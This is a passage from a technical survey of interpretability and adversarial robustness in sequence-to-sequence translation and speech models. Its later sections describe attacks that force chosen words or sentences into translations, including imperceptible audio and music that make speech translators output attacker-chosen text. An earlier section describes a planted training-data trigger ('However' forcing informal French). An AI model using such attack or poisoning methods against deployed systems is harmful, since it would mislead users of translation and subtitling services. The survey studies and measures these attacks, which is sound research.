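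Raising a weight creates a related problem, because it takes attention away from everything else. Mąka and colleagues therefore disregarded any loss of accuracy when they raised a weight to 0.99, since the loss might have come from reduced attention to other useful words. They interpreted only the gains from raising a weight and the losses from lowering it.

### One head and Whisper's repetitions

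To stop Whisper's repetitions, Glazer and colleagues changed the output of the cross-attention, either by activation patching or by setting it to zero, so they didn't have to choose new weights. This shows whether a component matters, but not which part of the audio it was using.

After tracing most of the loops to layers 23 and 18, the team examined individual heads. Intervening on head 13 of layer 18 alone, one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, suppressed repetition by 78.1%. None of the pronoun heads in the translation models had nearly as large an effect, though interrupting a loop may be easier than improving pronoun choice.

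The figure cannot be a share of the study's 102 recordings, because 79 of them would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%, so it must refer to a different set of cases or to the amount of repeated text. The 13% of recordings credited to the whole of layer 18 looks small by comparison, but it counts only recordings that layer 23 had not already repaired. If the head does stop most loops, many recordings can be repaired in either layer.

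Glazer and colleagues describe the head as playing a "disproportionately critical role" in controlling repetition. Their intervention shows that changing the head is often enough to end a loop, but not that the head starts one. A loop may need several components to keep it going, and interrupting any of them would stop it. To test whether the head can cause a loop, researchers could copy its output from a repeating run into the run for an ordinary recording and see whether Whisper begins to repeat itself. Before switching the head off in a working system, a developer would also have to check that Whisper still transcribes ordinary recordings correctly without it.

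## What do edits to the source, the prefix and the hidden states add?

An attention edit tests one way the source can influence the next word. When Moradi and colleagues gave their model contradictory attention weights, about half of the output tokens stayed the same, so those tokens must have depended on something else. To find out what, an analyst can change the source words, the words the model has already produced, or the vectors inside the network.

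### Replacing one word and comparing the runs

In Seq2Seq-Vis, a user can type a new source sentence or click a word to see possible substitutes. The tool shows a word cloud of the words whose embeddings are closest to the original word's, and clicking one starts a new translation.

Strobelt and colleagues intended these substitutions as small, reasonable variations, but words with close embeddings can differ in meaning. Opposites occur in similar contexts, so *hell* ("light") may well appear in the cloud around *dunkel* ("dark"). Replacing *dunkel* with a synonym such as *finster* should leave the translation almost unchanged, so a large change would be a sign of instability. Replacing it with *hell* tests whether *dark* in the translation comes from the source or only from the English context.

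The tool overlays the two runs, with the original in green and the new one in violet, as in the comparison of *March* and *May*. To save space, it shows the beam-search tree for only one run. A user who suspects that the substitution affected the search has to swap the runs and look at each tree in turn.

When an edit replaces a word, the output may change because of the new word rather than the loss of the old one, so a second substitution is a useful control. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) took 200 sentences that a Romanian-English model had translated well and inserted either a token for unknown words or the common Romanian token *e* at the same various positions. The unknown token damaged the translations far more, especially near the beginning of the sentence. The same edit did much less damage to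 an Estonian-English model's translations.

### A hundred edits instead of one

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, automated source editing. Their method first generates variations of a sentence with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and reconstructs a sentence from it. Adding random noise to the vector produces similar sentences. In the translation tests, the model translated 100 variations of each sentence.

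The method then fits a logistic regression for each word $y_j$ of the original translation:

$$P(y_j \in \tilde y \mid \tilde x) = \sigma\big(\theta_j^{\top} \phi(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a variation of the source and $\tilde y$ is its translation. The vector $\phi(\tilde x)$ has a 1 for each original source word still present and a 0 for each missing one, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The coefficients $\theta_j$ estimate how strongly each source word raises the chance of $y_j$ appearing. A partitioning program then groups the source and target words so that as few strong links as possible run between groups, taking into account that some coefficients are more uncertain than others.

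The method needs only inputs and outputs, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could apply it to Microsoft's Azure translation service and even to a human translator. In their most convincing test, they planted a fault in the training data. They added *However* to the start of the English sentence in about 6,000 English-French pairs where the French used informal address, such as *tu* ("you"). They then mixed these with a million pairs that did not contain *however* and trained a model on the mixture.

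The model translated *However, you might think this is good* as *Tu peux penser…* ("You can think…"). The method found strong links from *however* to both *tu* and *peux*, although *however* is unrelated to either. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed *however*, the model switched to formal address, which confirmed the planted fault.

Some of the generated sentences are far from natural. At the strongest noise settings, variations of *Students said they looked forward to his class* included *What having they: visit to his language?* The regression also uses only which original words disappeared, so it cannot separate harmless replacements from disruptive ones.

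The link from *however* to *peux* may be indirect. The model translates each variation from the beginning, so removing *however* can also change the words before the verb. In French, *tu* takes *peux* and the formal *vous* takes *pouvez*, so *however* may have affected the verb only through the pronoun.

### Crossing the source with the prefix

Prefix decoding can separate these two routes. The analyst runs all four combinations of the two sources and two prefixes and records the log-probability of *peux* for each. The numbers below are invented.

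| Source | Forced prefix | Log-probability of *peux* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With *however* | *Tu* | −0.3 | 74% |
| Without *however* | *Tu* | −0.5 | 61% |
| With *however* | *Vous* | −2.8 | 6% |
| Without *however* | *Vous* | −3.4 | 3% |

With an ordinary source edit, a developer sees only the first and last rows, between which the log-probability falls by 3.1. In the middle rows, removing *however* lowers it by just 0.2 if the prefix stays the same, while changing the prefix lowers it by 2.5. Removing *however* therefore has most of its effect by changing the prefix. It makes sense for a developer to investigate why the model chose *tu*, because the verb mostly follows from that choice.

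The two separate effects add up to 2.7. The remaining 0.4 is an interaction, because removing *however* causes a drop of 0.2 after *Tu* but 0.6 after *Vous*. The prefix accounts for 2.5 of the total (81%) if the analyst changes it first and 2.9 (94%) if she changes it second. Reporting all four numbers avoids having to choose an order.

The interaction also depends on the scale. Removing *however* lowers the probability by about 13 percentage points after *Tu* and only 3 after *Vous*, so on this scale the source seems to matter more with the original prefix. The prefix has the larger effect on both scales.

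A user can produce all four runs in Seq2Seq-Vis by forcing the prefix *Vous* with the original source, then swapping to the run with the edited source and forcing *Tu*. Both pronouns are correct translations of *you*, so both combinations probably occurred in the training data. An unrelated prefix could disrupt the model more generally, and the user would then learn little about *however* from the comparison.

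### How much the source and the prefix contribute

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) used random noise in a similar way on a German-English Transformer. They added a little noise to the source embeddings, kept the prefix fixed and measured how much the probability of the next token varied. They then added noise to the prefix and kept the source fixed.

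In one sentence, the prediction of *gentlemen* depended largely on the prefix, which contained *ladies and*. The model split the surname *Burtone* into three pieces. It predicted the first piece almost entirely from the source, but the second also depended on the first. Ferrando and Costa-jussà never disturbed the source and prefix together, so they could not measure how the two interact. If either input alone could support a word, adding noise to just one might barely affect the prediction.

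Other methods divide each prediction into shares. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, start from the score of the most probable token and distribute it backwards through the layers, keeping the total constant. If $R_t(x_i)$ is the share of source token $i$ and $R_t(y_j)$ the share of an earlier target token $j$, then

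$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

In English-French Transformers, the source share, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs, fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. This fits the result of Moradi and colleagues, whose model nearly always kept that token when they changed the attention.

When Voita and colleagues forced the model to continue from an unrelated French sentence, the source share dropped at every position, even after a one-token prefix. They link this to hallucination, in which the model continues its own text and makes little use of the source. Exposing the model to imperfect prefixes during training reduced the problem, and models with more training data generally relied more on the source.

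Debugging requires knowing how much the source and the prefix each contribute to a single prediction. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) provide a method for measuring this in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. They induced hallucinations by inserting the unknown-word token into the prefix, and counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score fell from at least 20 to at most 3. In these cases the model largely ignored the source. In a multilingual model, the source also contributed much less to translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish.

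Such figures alone are not enough to diagnose a hallucination. Tang and colleagues found that source contributions were more evenly spread in hallucinated translations, with an average entropy of 3.91 compared with 3.51 in correct ones. Both groups had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so they overlap considerably.

Large language models also rely more on the prefix as the translation proceeds. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) reports this for the Tower models, and *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) for a Llama 2 model translating from Chinese to English. But in *Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2024), adding deliberately non-fluent target sentences to small training sets made models rely more on the source.

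The shares depend on the rules for dividing the score. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions because they found that including negative ones gave unreasonable-looking patterns. An analyst also can't infer from a source share of 30% how much the probability would fall if a particular source word changed. Analysts can use the shares to quickly find predictions worth testing, then use the four crossed runs to measure the effect of a specific edit.

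### Copying a hidden state from another run

A source edit changes all the encoder states at once. Activation patching can copy one state at a time, so it can narrow down which of them matter.

Suppose the *clean* run has the source *Es wird dunkel* and the *corrupted* run has *Es wird hell*. The analyst forces the prefix *It gets* in both and measures the log-probability of *dark*, which is −0.4 in the clean run and −4.4 in the corrupted one. She then repeats the corrupted run but replaces the encoder state for *hell* with the clean state for *dunkel*. The log-probability of *dark* rises to −1.4. The normalised score is

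$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{-1.4 - (-4.4)}{-0.4 - (-4.4)} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean value completely. Scores can also be negative or above 1. If the clean and corrupted values are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the score is unreliable.

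If the analyst copies all the final encoder states, the score is always 1, because the decoder receives the source only through these states and the patched run is therefore the same as the clean run. It is more informative to find how few copied states are enough.

Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, decoded speech from recordings of one person's brain activity as they spoke sentences aloud, mimed them and imagined saying them. Copying internal states from runs on spoken sentences into runs on imagined ones improved the decoded speech, and copying in the other direction made it much worse. But all the information in their network passes through the layers they patched, so replacing a whole layer reproduces the output of the other run.

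In the partial-patch experiments, copying a quarter of the recurrent layer's time steps, from the early to middle part of the sequence, produced the largest gains. In the layer before it, copying the highest-ranked channels worked better than copying the same number of random ones. This suggests that the useful information was concentrated in part of the network.

### What a high score does and does not establish

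In the *dunkel* example, a score of 0.75 supports the conclusion that, for this pair of sources and this prefix, the copied state contains enough information to restore most of the model's preference for *dark*, measured in log-probability. Other states may contain the same information, and the result may not hold for other sentences.

The score also depends on the metric. The three log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of 67% for the clean run, 1.2% for the corrupted run and 25% for the patched run, which give a score of only 0.36. As with attention edits, checking only the most probable word may hide the effect completely. She should choose the metric before running the experiment so that she can't pick the one that makes the component she favours look important.

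The experimenter must also choose how to corrupt the source. *Dunkel* and *hell* are both adjectives, so both runs contain the information that an adjective follows *wird*. Patching cannot reveal where the model stores this information, because copying it from one run to the other changes nothing. Replacing *dunkel* with an unknown-word token would remove the information, but Tang and colleagues' experiment shows that such a token can disrupt the whole translation. The score would then partly measure recovery from that disruption. Patching between an ordinary source and an adversarial version of it (discussed in a later section) raises the same issue.

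The direction of copying matters when components act as backups for one another. Suppose either of two attention heads can deliver the information about *dunkel*. Copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run restores *dark*, so that head is sufficient. Copying its corrupted output into the clean run has no effect, because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one does not bring back *dark*, but corrupting either one removes it. Testing both directions distinguishes these cases. It would also show whether Whisper's repetition head can start a loop as well as stop one.

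Patching can also create combinations of states that the model would never produce. In the example, the decoder receives a state from the *dunkel* sentence alongside neighbouring states from the *hell* sentence. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that, in the final encoder layer, a token contributes only 41% of the state at its own position in their bilingual model and about 47% in the multilingual one. The copied state therefore also contains information about the other words, and the neighbouring states still contain traces of *hell*. The decoder's response to this mixture may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

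As a control, the analyst could copy a state for a different adjective from another sentence, which creates a similar mismatch without supplying *dunkel*. If *dark* becomes more probable with the *dunkel* state but not with the control, the mismatch alone probably does not explain the increase. Maghsoudi and Mishra similarly compared the parts of the network they had selected with random parts of the same size.

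### Steering Whisper away from hallucinations

Patching copies a state from one particular run, whereas *steering* shifts the states in a fixed direction that developers can calculate in advance and apply to every input. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried steering Whisper's encoder states to stop the model from transcribing noise as speech.

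They first ran Whisper on about 62,000 recordings without speech and divided them according to whether the model hallucinated. For the simpler version, they subtracted the average encoder state of the hallucinating group from that of the other group. They added the resulting vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the state $h_t$ at every time step:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

The second version uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that converts each state into a much longer list of features, only 50 of which are active at a time. Aparin and colleagues used a classifier to find the features that best predicted hallucination. They shifted 25 of these in Whisper small and 10 in Whisper large-v3, then converted the list back into an encoder state.

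The simpler version had a limited effect. Applied to the last encoder layer, it lowered the hallucination rate on new recordings from 72.63% to 65.55% for the small model and from 86.88% to 82.37% for large-v3. The feature-based version did much better, but it made the transcription of ordinary speech worse:

| Measure | Small, before | Small, after | Large-v3, before | Large-v3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
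| Hallucination rate without speech | 72.63% | 14.11% | 86.88% | 27.33% |
| Word error rate, English (LibriSpeech, clean) | 3.50% | 4.45% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| Word error rate, English (LibriSpeech, other) | 10.28% | 11.34% | 4.02% | 7.58% |
| Character error rate, Chinese (FLEURS) | 21.96% | 79.01% | 9.29% | 59.92% |
| Character error rate, Chinese (AISHELL-1) | 26.98% | 92.98% | 10.54% | 66.24% |

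Aparin and colleagues describe the loss on speech as small, which is reasonable for the small model in English. But large-v3's errors on the harder English recordings nearly doubled, and both models became almost unusable in Chinese. These large-v3 results come from steering two layers. Steering only the last layer gave a similar hallucination rate of 29.03% and kept the English error rates at 2.38% and 4.87%, but the Chinese error rates still rose to about 40%.

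Part of the damage comes from the sparse autoencoder itself. Passing the small model's states through it without steering raised the error rate on AISHELL-1 from 26.98% to 36.04%, averaged over layers. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech. If so, it would turn Chinese recordings into states that Whisper does not normally produce.

The hallucination rate is also an indirect measure. Whisper has a filter that rejects a recording if the model assigns a high probability to the absence of speech and a low average probability to the words it wrote. Aparin and colleagues count every non-speech recording that passes the filter as a hallucination, without examining the text. A model can have a low hallucination rate on this measure even if it transcribes speech badly. Steering the small model's first layer lowered the rate to 0.89% but raised the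 word error rate on English speech above 110%.

Aparin and colleagues argue that hallucinations are already reflected in the encoder states and do not arise only in the decoder. Their classifiers partly support this, predicting hallucinations from the encoder states well above chance. But an earlier method, Calm-Whisper, also reduced hallucinations by switching off a few decoder heads. On one set of city sounds, it lowered large-v3's hallucination rate from 95.98% to 24.10%, while steering two encoder layers lowered it to 19.88%. Reducing errors by changing one component therefore does not rule out a cause in the other, as with the misheard words that Glazer and colleagues repaired.

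Fine-tuning the same decoder heads lowered the rate further, to 15.51%, and left the English error rates almost unchanged at 2.19% and 4.13%. Steering avoids retraining, but it affects every recording, including those with speech. Limiting it to recordings without speech would require a reliable speech detector, which could instead remove those recordings before they reach Whisper.

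## What counts as a successful adversarial input to a sequence-to-sequence model?

To judge whether an adversarial input has succeeded, one has to know what the model should have produced for the altered source. If someone changes *Es wird dunkel* to *Es wird hell*, the model is right to change its translation from *It gets dark* to *It gets light*. But if they only swap two letters in *dunkel*, a German reader would still understand the sentence, so a different translation would be a mistake.

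Attackers of image classifiers can largely avoid this problem by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see. Text is harder because readers usually notice even one changed character. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an adversarial input should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output.

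### Weighing the two losses

Let $x'$ be the altered source, $y^*$ a human reference translation, and $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ the model's translations of the original and altered source. With a similarity measure $s$ that runs from 0 to 1, Michel and colleagues calculate

$$d = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s(y^*, \hat y) - s(y^*, \hat y')}{s(y^*, \hat y)}\right), \qquad S = s(x, x') + d$$

Here $d$ is the fraction by which the translation's similarity to the reference falls. The attack succeeds if $S > 1$, meaning the output has lost more similarity than the source has.

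In an invented example, a misspelling leaves the source similarity at 0.8 and lowers the translation's similarity to *It gets dark* from 0.9 to 0.5. Then $d$ is 0.44 and $S$ is 1.24, so the attack succeeds. Replacing *dunkel* with *hell* lowers the source similarity to 0.6 and the translation's similarity from 0.9 to 0.6. Then $S$ is 0.93, so the attack correctly fails.

Human raters are the best judges of similarity, but they are slow and expensive. For most of their experiments, Michel and colleagues used chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for French sources and 0.50 for English outputs, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU. With correlations at that level, scores for individual examples can easily be wrong. In one of their examples, misspelling two words of a French sentence about July 1969 removed the month from the translation,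 but the measured loss was zero.

They used the criterion to study general degradation, where the attacker only wants a worse translation. A program replaced three words per sentence in Czech, German and French sources, choosing the replacements with the greatest estimated harm. The table gives the French-English results for a Transformer whose input is split into pieces of words, with all values multiplied by 100.

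| Permitted replacements | Source similarity | Loss in the output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the vocabulary | 72.7 | 25.3 | 97.9 |
| One of the ten closest embeddings | 76.5 | 18.6 | 95.2 |
| A misspelling of the original | 88.0 | 17.9 | 105.8 |

Unrestricted replacement changed the source even more than the translation, though it would be the most successful attack if judged by the output alone. Misspellings were the only type of attack that averaged above 100 for every model and language pair.

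The distinction also matters when developers train a model on altered sentences to make it more robust. When Michel and colleagues trained a word-based LSTM for French on misspelled sources alone, the loss from misspelling attacks fell from 23.6% to 15.7%, and the model's score on ordinary text hardly changed (from 55.7 to 55.6 chrF). Training on unrestricted replacements lowered that score to 53.4 and gave no protection against misspellings. Many of those altered sources probably no longer matched their paired translations, so the model learned from incorrect examples.

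### Removing or replacing a chosen word

Making a model's output worse in general may be too easy a goal. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, attacked models that read words letter by letter. When they made one small edit to each word, German-English BLEU was between 3.9 and 6.9, compared with 31.8 for unaltered text with beam search. Random edits did almost as much damage as edits chosen with the model's gradients.

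Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore set two narrower goals: removing a chosen word from the translation, and replacing it with another chosen word. In one example, an edit to a single German word changed *therapist* to *psychopath* in the English output. An attack should leave the rest of the translation unchanged. To measure this, they divide the BLEU overlap between the old and new translations by the overlap that a perfect attack would leave. The result must reach a threshold, which the experimenter can raise.

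Access to the model's gradients helped a lot with these goals. To remove a word from a German-English translation, the program with gradients needed 1.9 character changes on average, while random editing needed 6.5. These averages include attacks that removed the word but damaged the rest of the sentence. Replacing a word succeeded much less often than removing one, even when the model had ranked the new word second. When the new word was ranked hundredth, the success rate was less than a tenth of the rate for the second-ranked word.

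Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed an edit only if it did not produce another word in the vocabulary, because a change such as *Nacht* ("night") to *nackt* ("naked") should change the translation. But this rule does not keep the source readable. In the example where *competition* became *throwaway planet*, the edits had turned the German word into a string of letters that no reader would recognise. A human translator could not have recovered *competition* either, but a careful one would have marked the word as unreadable instead of substituting an unrelated phrase.

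An attack meant to remove a word's translation can also appear to succeed when the model has only used a synonym. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) gives an example in which the expected Chinese translation of *working* disappeared, but the output contained another valid translation. The paper's stricter definition requires that none of the word's accepted translations appear in the output and lets the attacker change only the other words in the source.

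### Forced keywords and different summaries

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) had more ambitious goals. They tried to make LSTM models include randomly chosen keywords in the output, or produce an output that differed from the original output at every word position. They tested translation into German on 500 English sentences averaging 11.5 words, and summarisation on three sets of news texts. The summarisation results below are for Gigaword, a set of 1,000 texts averaging 30 words.

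| Goal | Success, translation | Source words changed | Success, summarisation | Source words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching word at any position | 89.4% | 3.5 | 86.0% | 2.2 |
| One keyword | 100% | 1.8 | 99.8% | 2.0 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 96.5% | 5.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 43.0% | 8.9 |

For the translation model, forcing three keywords meant changing almost half of an average sentence. To check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, Cheng and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on 500 of them and found that only 2.2% had changed category. This doesn't show that the meaning was kept, because two texts can have the same sentiment and report different events.

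Their own examples show how much this check misses. To force the words *police arrest* into a summary about food shortages in North Korea, the program put *detectives* and *apprehended* into the source. The new summary, *north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages*, is nonsense, but so is the altered source, and the model summarised it fairly faithfully. The keyword figures therefore measure how well an attacker can control the output, but are weak evidence of how often the model makes a mistake that a reader of the source would not.

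The other goal has a different weakness, which is that an input can meet it by improving the output. In one case, changing a single word turned the summary *asia 's leaders are a man of the world* into *a vision for the world*. This counts as a success because the two summaries never have the same word in the same position, although both contain *world*. The source was about a prime minister with a bold vision for his country, so the second summary is arguably better.

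### When the meaning flips and the translation stays the same

In October 2020, a user of Google Translate reported a failure in the opposite direction. The system correctly translated the English sentence *John Biden just win the election* into Chinese. When *lost* replaced *win*, the translation did not change, so it stated the opposite of the source.

*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to criticise tests that compare the new output with the old reference. The criterion of Michel and colleagues cannot detect the failure, because the unchanged translation makes $d$ zero and $S$ then cannot exceed 1, however serious the error is.

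Comparing the new translation with the old reference can also produce a false success. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, edits to a Chinese sentence replaced *high and new technologies* with *high-level leadership* and *development* with *growth*. The model translated both changes correctly, but its BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.2 to 2.9. The two source sentences had a BLEU similarity of 61.3. With BLEU as the similarity measure, $S$ would be 0.61 + 0.93 = 1.54, so a correct translation would count as a successful attack.

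Their alternative is to translate the output back into the source language and compare it with the sentence that went in. If $f$ is the model under attack and $g$ translates in the other direction, the effect of the attack is

$$E = s\big(x,\, g(f(x))\big) - s\big(x',\, g(f(x'))\big)$$

This method compares the altered source with its back-translation, so it needs no new reference translation. An error in the back-translation could still make the first model appear to have failed, so Zhang and colleagues used strong models for that step and required that the original sentence be preserved when translated and back-translated.

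The method does not necessarily catch the election example either. Suppose the Chinese sentence is translated back as *John Biden just won the election* both times. This differs by one word from both the version with *win* and the version with *lost*, so BLEU gives both pairs the same score and $E$ is zero. The measure would detect the error if the original sentence had contained the grammatical *won*. But a one-word difference can be a harmless change of tense or a reversal of meaning, and word overlap cannot distinguish them.

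The round-trip method is better suited to larger failures. Zhang and colleagues used their own models to choose replacements for 20% of the words in Chinese news sentences, then gave the altered sentences to two public translation services, Baidu and Bing. Reconstruction quality fell from 41.8 BLEU to between 17 and 19 for Baidu, and from 38.2 to around 15 for Bing. Attackers could therefore damage the output of these services without access to their parameters.

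### One token too many

An attack can also add tokens to the source. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) described a way to provoke hallucinations. According to the online notes *Hallucination*, the team inserted a single token into German sentences that a recurrent model had translated reasonably well, and counted a hallucination if the translation's adjusted BLEU score dropped from above 0.09 to 0.01 or less.

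According to the notes, the team could make the model hallucinate on 73% of the sentences when the model chose the most probable token at each step, and on 48% with beam search. These figures appear to be the share of sentences for which at least one inserted word caused a hallucination, so any particular insertion is less likely to cause one. A small two-layer Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. The outputs included fluent sentences on other subjects, repetitive text, text left mostly in German and translations that skipped to the end.

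This test does not measure the change in the source, but that is hardly necessary when the two translations have almost no words in common. Inserting *not* should change a translation, but it cannot justify a difference that large. Because the threshold is low, the test misses smaller errors.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) distinguish hallucinations caused by altering the source from natural ones, which occur when the source is unaltered. The same weakness can cause both. Tang and colleagues provoked errors by inserting an unknown-word token, and also found that translation quality was lowest for sentences that already contained one.

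Agarwal and colleagues significantly reduced the problem by adding altered sentences to the training data, though the protection was reportedly strongest against the kinds of token and positions used in training. More training data also seems to help. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports that small alterations to the source almost never caused hallucinations in languages with plentiful data, while languages with less data remained vulnerable even in larger models. Model size alone did not explain the differences, since SMaLL100, a compact model trained to imitate a much larger one, hallucinated less than its teacher on languages with little or moderate data.

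Small changes to the input can make decoder-only models hallucinate too. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) tested LLaMA and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, on translating English sentences with misspellings, changed capitalization and inserted common words into Czech and Ukrainian. Instruction tuning lowered the hallucination rates, and combining several candidate translations lowered them further.

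### Speech translation

Most of these results come from older text models, many trained on only a few hundred thousand sentence pairs, so the percentages do not carry over to current systems. The most recent evidence comes from *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, in which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) forced speech translation models to produce sentences of the attacker's choice. Their illustration shows the translation becoming "Are you insane?" in several languages.

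According to Liu and colleagues, one version of the attack adds an imperceptible disturbance to recorded speech. Another uses generated music that sounds harmless to people but the model translates as the chosen sentence. They say such audio could corrupt the automatic subtitles of an online video or reach the microphone of a live translation system at a conference. They report that the attacks worked across several languages and models.

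The attacks target both standard models, such as Canary, which produce text for a separate speech synthesiser to read aloud, and models such as Seamless, which generate translated speech directly. Both kinds produce text first, so an attacker who controls the text also controls the meaning of the spoken translation. The attacks assume access to the model's parameters, so they are a more immediate concern for openly released models than for services that keep their parameters private.

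Cheng and colleagues argued that sequence-to-sequence models are naturally harder to attack than image classifiers, because their input consists of separate words and the number of possible outputs is almost unlimited. Speech removes the first obstacle because an audio signal, like an image, can change by very small amounts, so the attacker no longer has to choose between a visible misspelling and a different word. Success is also easier to judge. If listeners hear the same sentence as before, the source similarity is close to 1, and almost any substantial loss in the translation is a fault.

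The music attack fits the criterion less well, because there is no source sentence to preserve and the correct output is no translation at all. Liu and colleagues observed that the models already translate pure music into specific sentences, much as Whisper transcribes noise as speech. An attacker who uses music therefore exploits an existing fault and adds control over the words. To measure how much the attack itself contributes, one would have to compare how often the model produces the chosen sentence from adversarial music and from ordinary music.

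## Can probing show why an adversarial input succeeded?

An analyst investigating an adversarial input can usually compare it with the original source, which may differ from it by only a couple of letters. Suppose an attacker has swapped two letters in *dunkel*, and the model translates *Es wird dnukel* as *It gets loud* instead of *It gets dark*. The published use cases of Seq2Seq-Vis include no adversarial input, but the analyst can combine the tool's probes into a procedure:

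1. Find the first output token that differs between the clean run and the attacked run.
2. At that step, compare the most probable next words, the attention weights and the nearest neighbours of the hidden states.
3. Force the clean output as a prefix in the attacked run and see which later words still go wrong.
4. Restore the clean attention weights, then the clean encoder states one at a time, and measure how much of the right word's probability returns.

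### Where the two runs separate

Both outputs begin with *It gets* and first differ at the third token, so the difference must come from the source, through the current context vector, the decoder state or both.

The attack may have affected the model before the output changed. To check, the analyst forces the model to produce the whole translation of the clean input, once from the clean input and once from the adversarial one, and compares the log-probability of each token.

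| Forced token | Clean source | Attacked source | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *It* | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| *gets* | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| *dark* | −0.4 | −4.4 | 4.0 |
| End of sentence | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The misspelling had already made *gets* less probable, but not enough to change the output. The probability falls most at *dark*, and once the analyst forces that word, the model ends the sentence normally. In a longer sentence, the same test shows whether the first wrong word caused the later mistakes. If it did, the correct later words regain their normal probabilities after the clean prefix. If they stay improbable, the altered source is still making them so.

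Zeng and Xiong (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT*, measured both kinds of damage in an English-Japanese Transformer. They replaced words in the source, the correct target prefix, or both with similar words that a program chose to cause errors. The share of next words the model predicted correctly fell from 60.4% to 50.2% with altered sources, 52.7% with altered prefixes and 40.6% with both. The combined loss of about 20 percentage points is slightly more than the sum of the separate losses, about 18, so a bad prefix adds to the damage from a bad source. A model's own mistakes may do less harm than these deliberate substitutions.

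The analyst next compares the attention and the neighbourhoods at the step where *dark* should appear. If the attention is still mostly on the misspelt word, but the neighbours of its encoder state have changed from *dunkel* and *finster* to a mixture that includes *laut* ("loud"), that suggests the error arises in the encoder.

However, almost any misspelling changes some attention weights and some neighbours, even if the translation stays correct. To learn why this misspelling succeeded, the analyst needs to compare it with one that failed, such as *dunkell*, if the model still translates *dunkell* as *dark*. If the encoder state for *dunkell* is just as far from the clean state as the one for *dnukel*, the size of the shift cannot explain the error. If only *dnukel* has *laut* among its neighbours, the direction of the shift is a more plausible explanation.

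### Restoring attention and encoder states

The analyst now uses activation patching to copy some activations from the clean run into the attacked one. For each patch, she forces the output prefix *It gets* and measures how much of the lost log-probability of *dark* is restored.

| Run | Log-probability of *dark* | Probability | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.4 | 67% | – |
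| Attacked | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Attacked, with clean attention weights | −3.6 | 2.7% | 20% |
| Attacked, with the clean encoder state for the edited word | −1.0 | 37% | 85% |

In this example, the encoder state for the misspelt word matters much more than the attention weights. This also holds when measured by probability, although the shares are then only 54% and 2%, respectively.

The shares in the table add up to 105% because the two repairs overlap. Restoring an encoder state also changes the attention weights. To separate the effects, the analyst can restore the state but hold the weights at their attacked values. If *dark* then scores −1.2, the content of the state accounts for 80% on its own.

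The 20% for attention is also hard to interpret on its own. The clean weights direct the decoder to the third source position, but in the attacked run that position holds the damaged state. If the attack both diverted the attention and damaged the state, restoring the attention would help little unless she also repaired the state.

Replacing attention weights can also make the output worse. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that replacing cross-attention weights in translation models often caused large drops in quality, while some similar changes to the encoder's self-attention were highly effective. These changes were made during training, so their effects during decoding may differ.

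The 85% for the encoder state is partly expected, because the attacker changed one word and the analyst restored the state for that word. If she did this before the first encoder layer, where each vector represents only its own token, she would undo the attack completely and the score would always be 100%. In later layers, the neighbouring states also contain information about the misspelling, so restoring one position usually recovers less. She can repeat the test at each layer to see where the damage spreads. A score of 85% at the final layer suggests that most of the damage stayed at the misspelt word. If the score were 30%, she would look for damage in the states for *es* and *wird*.

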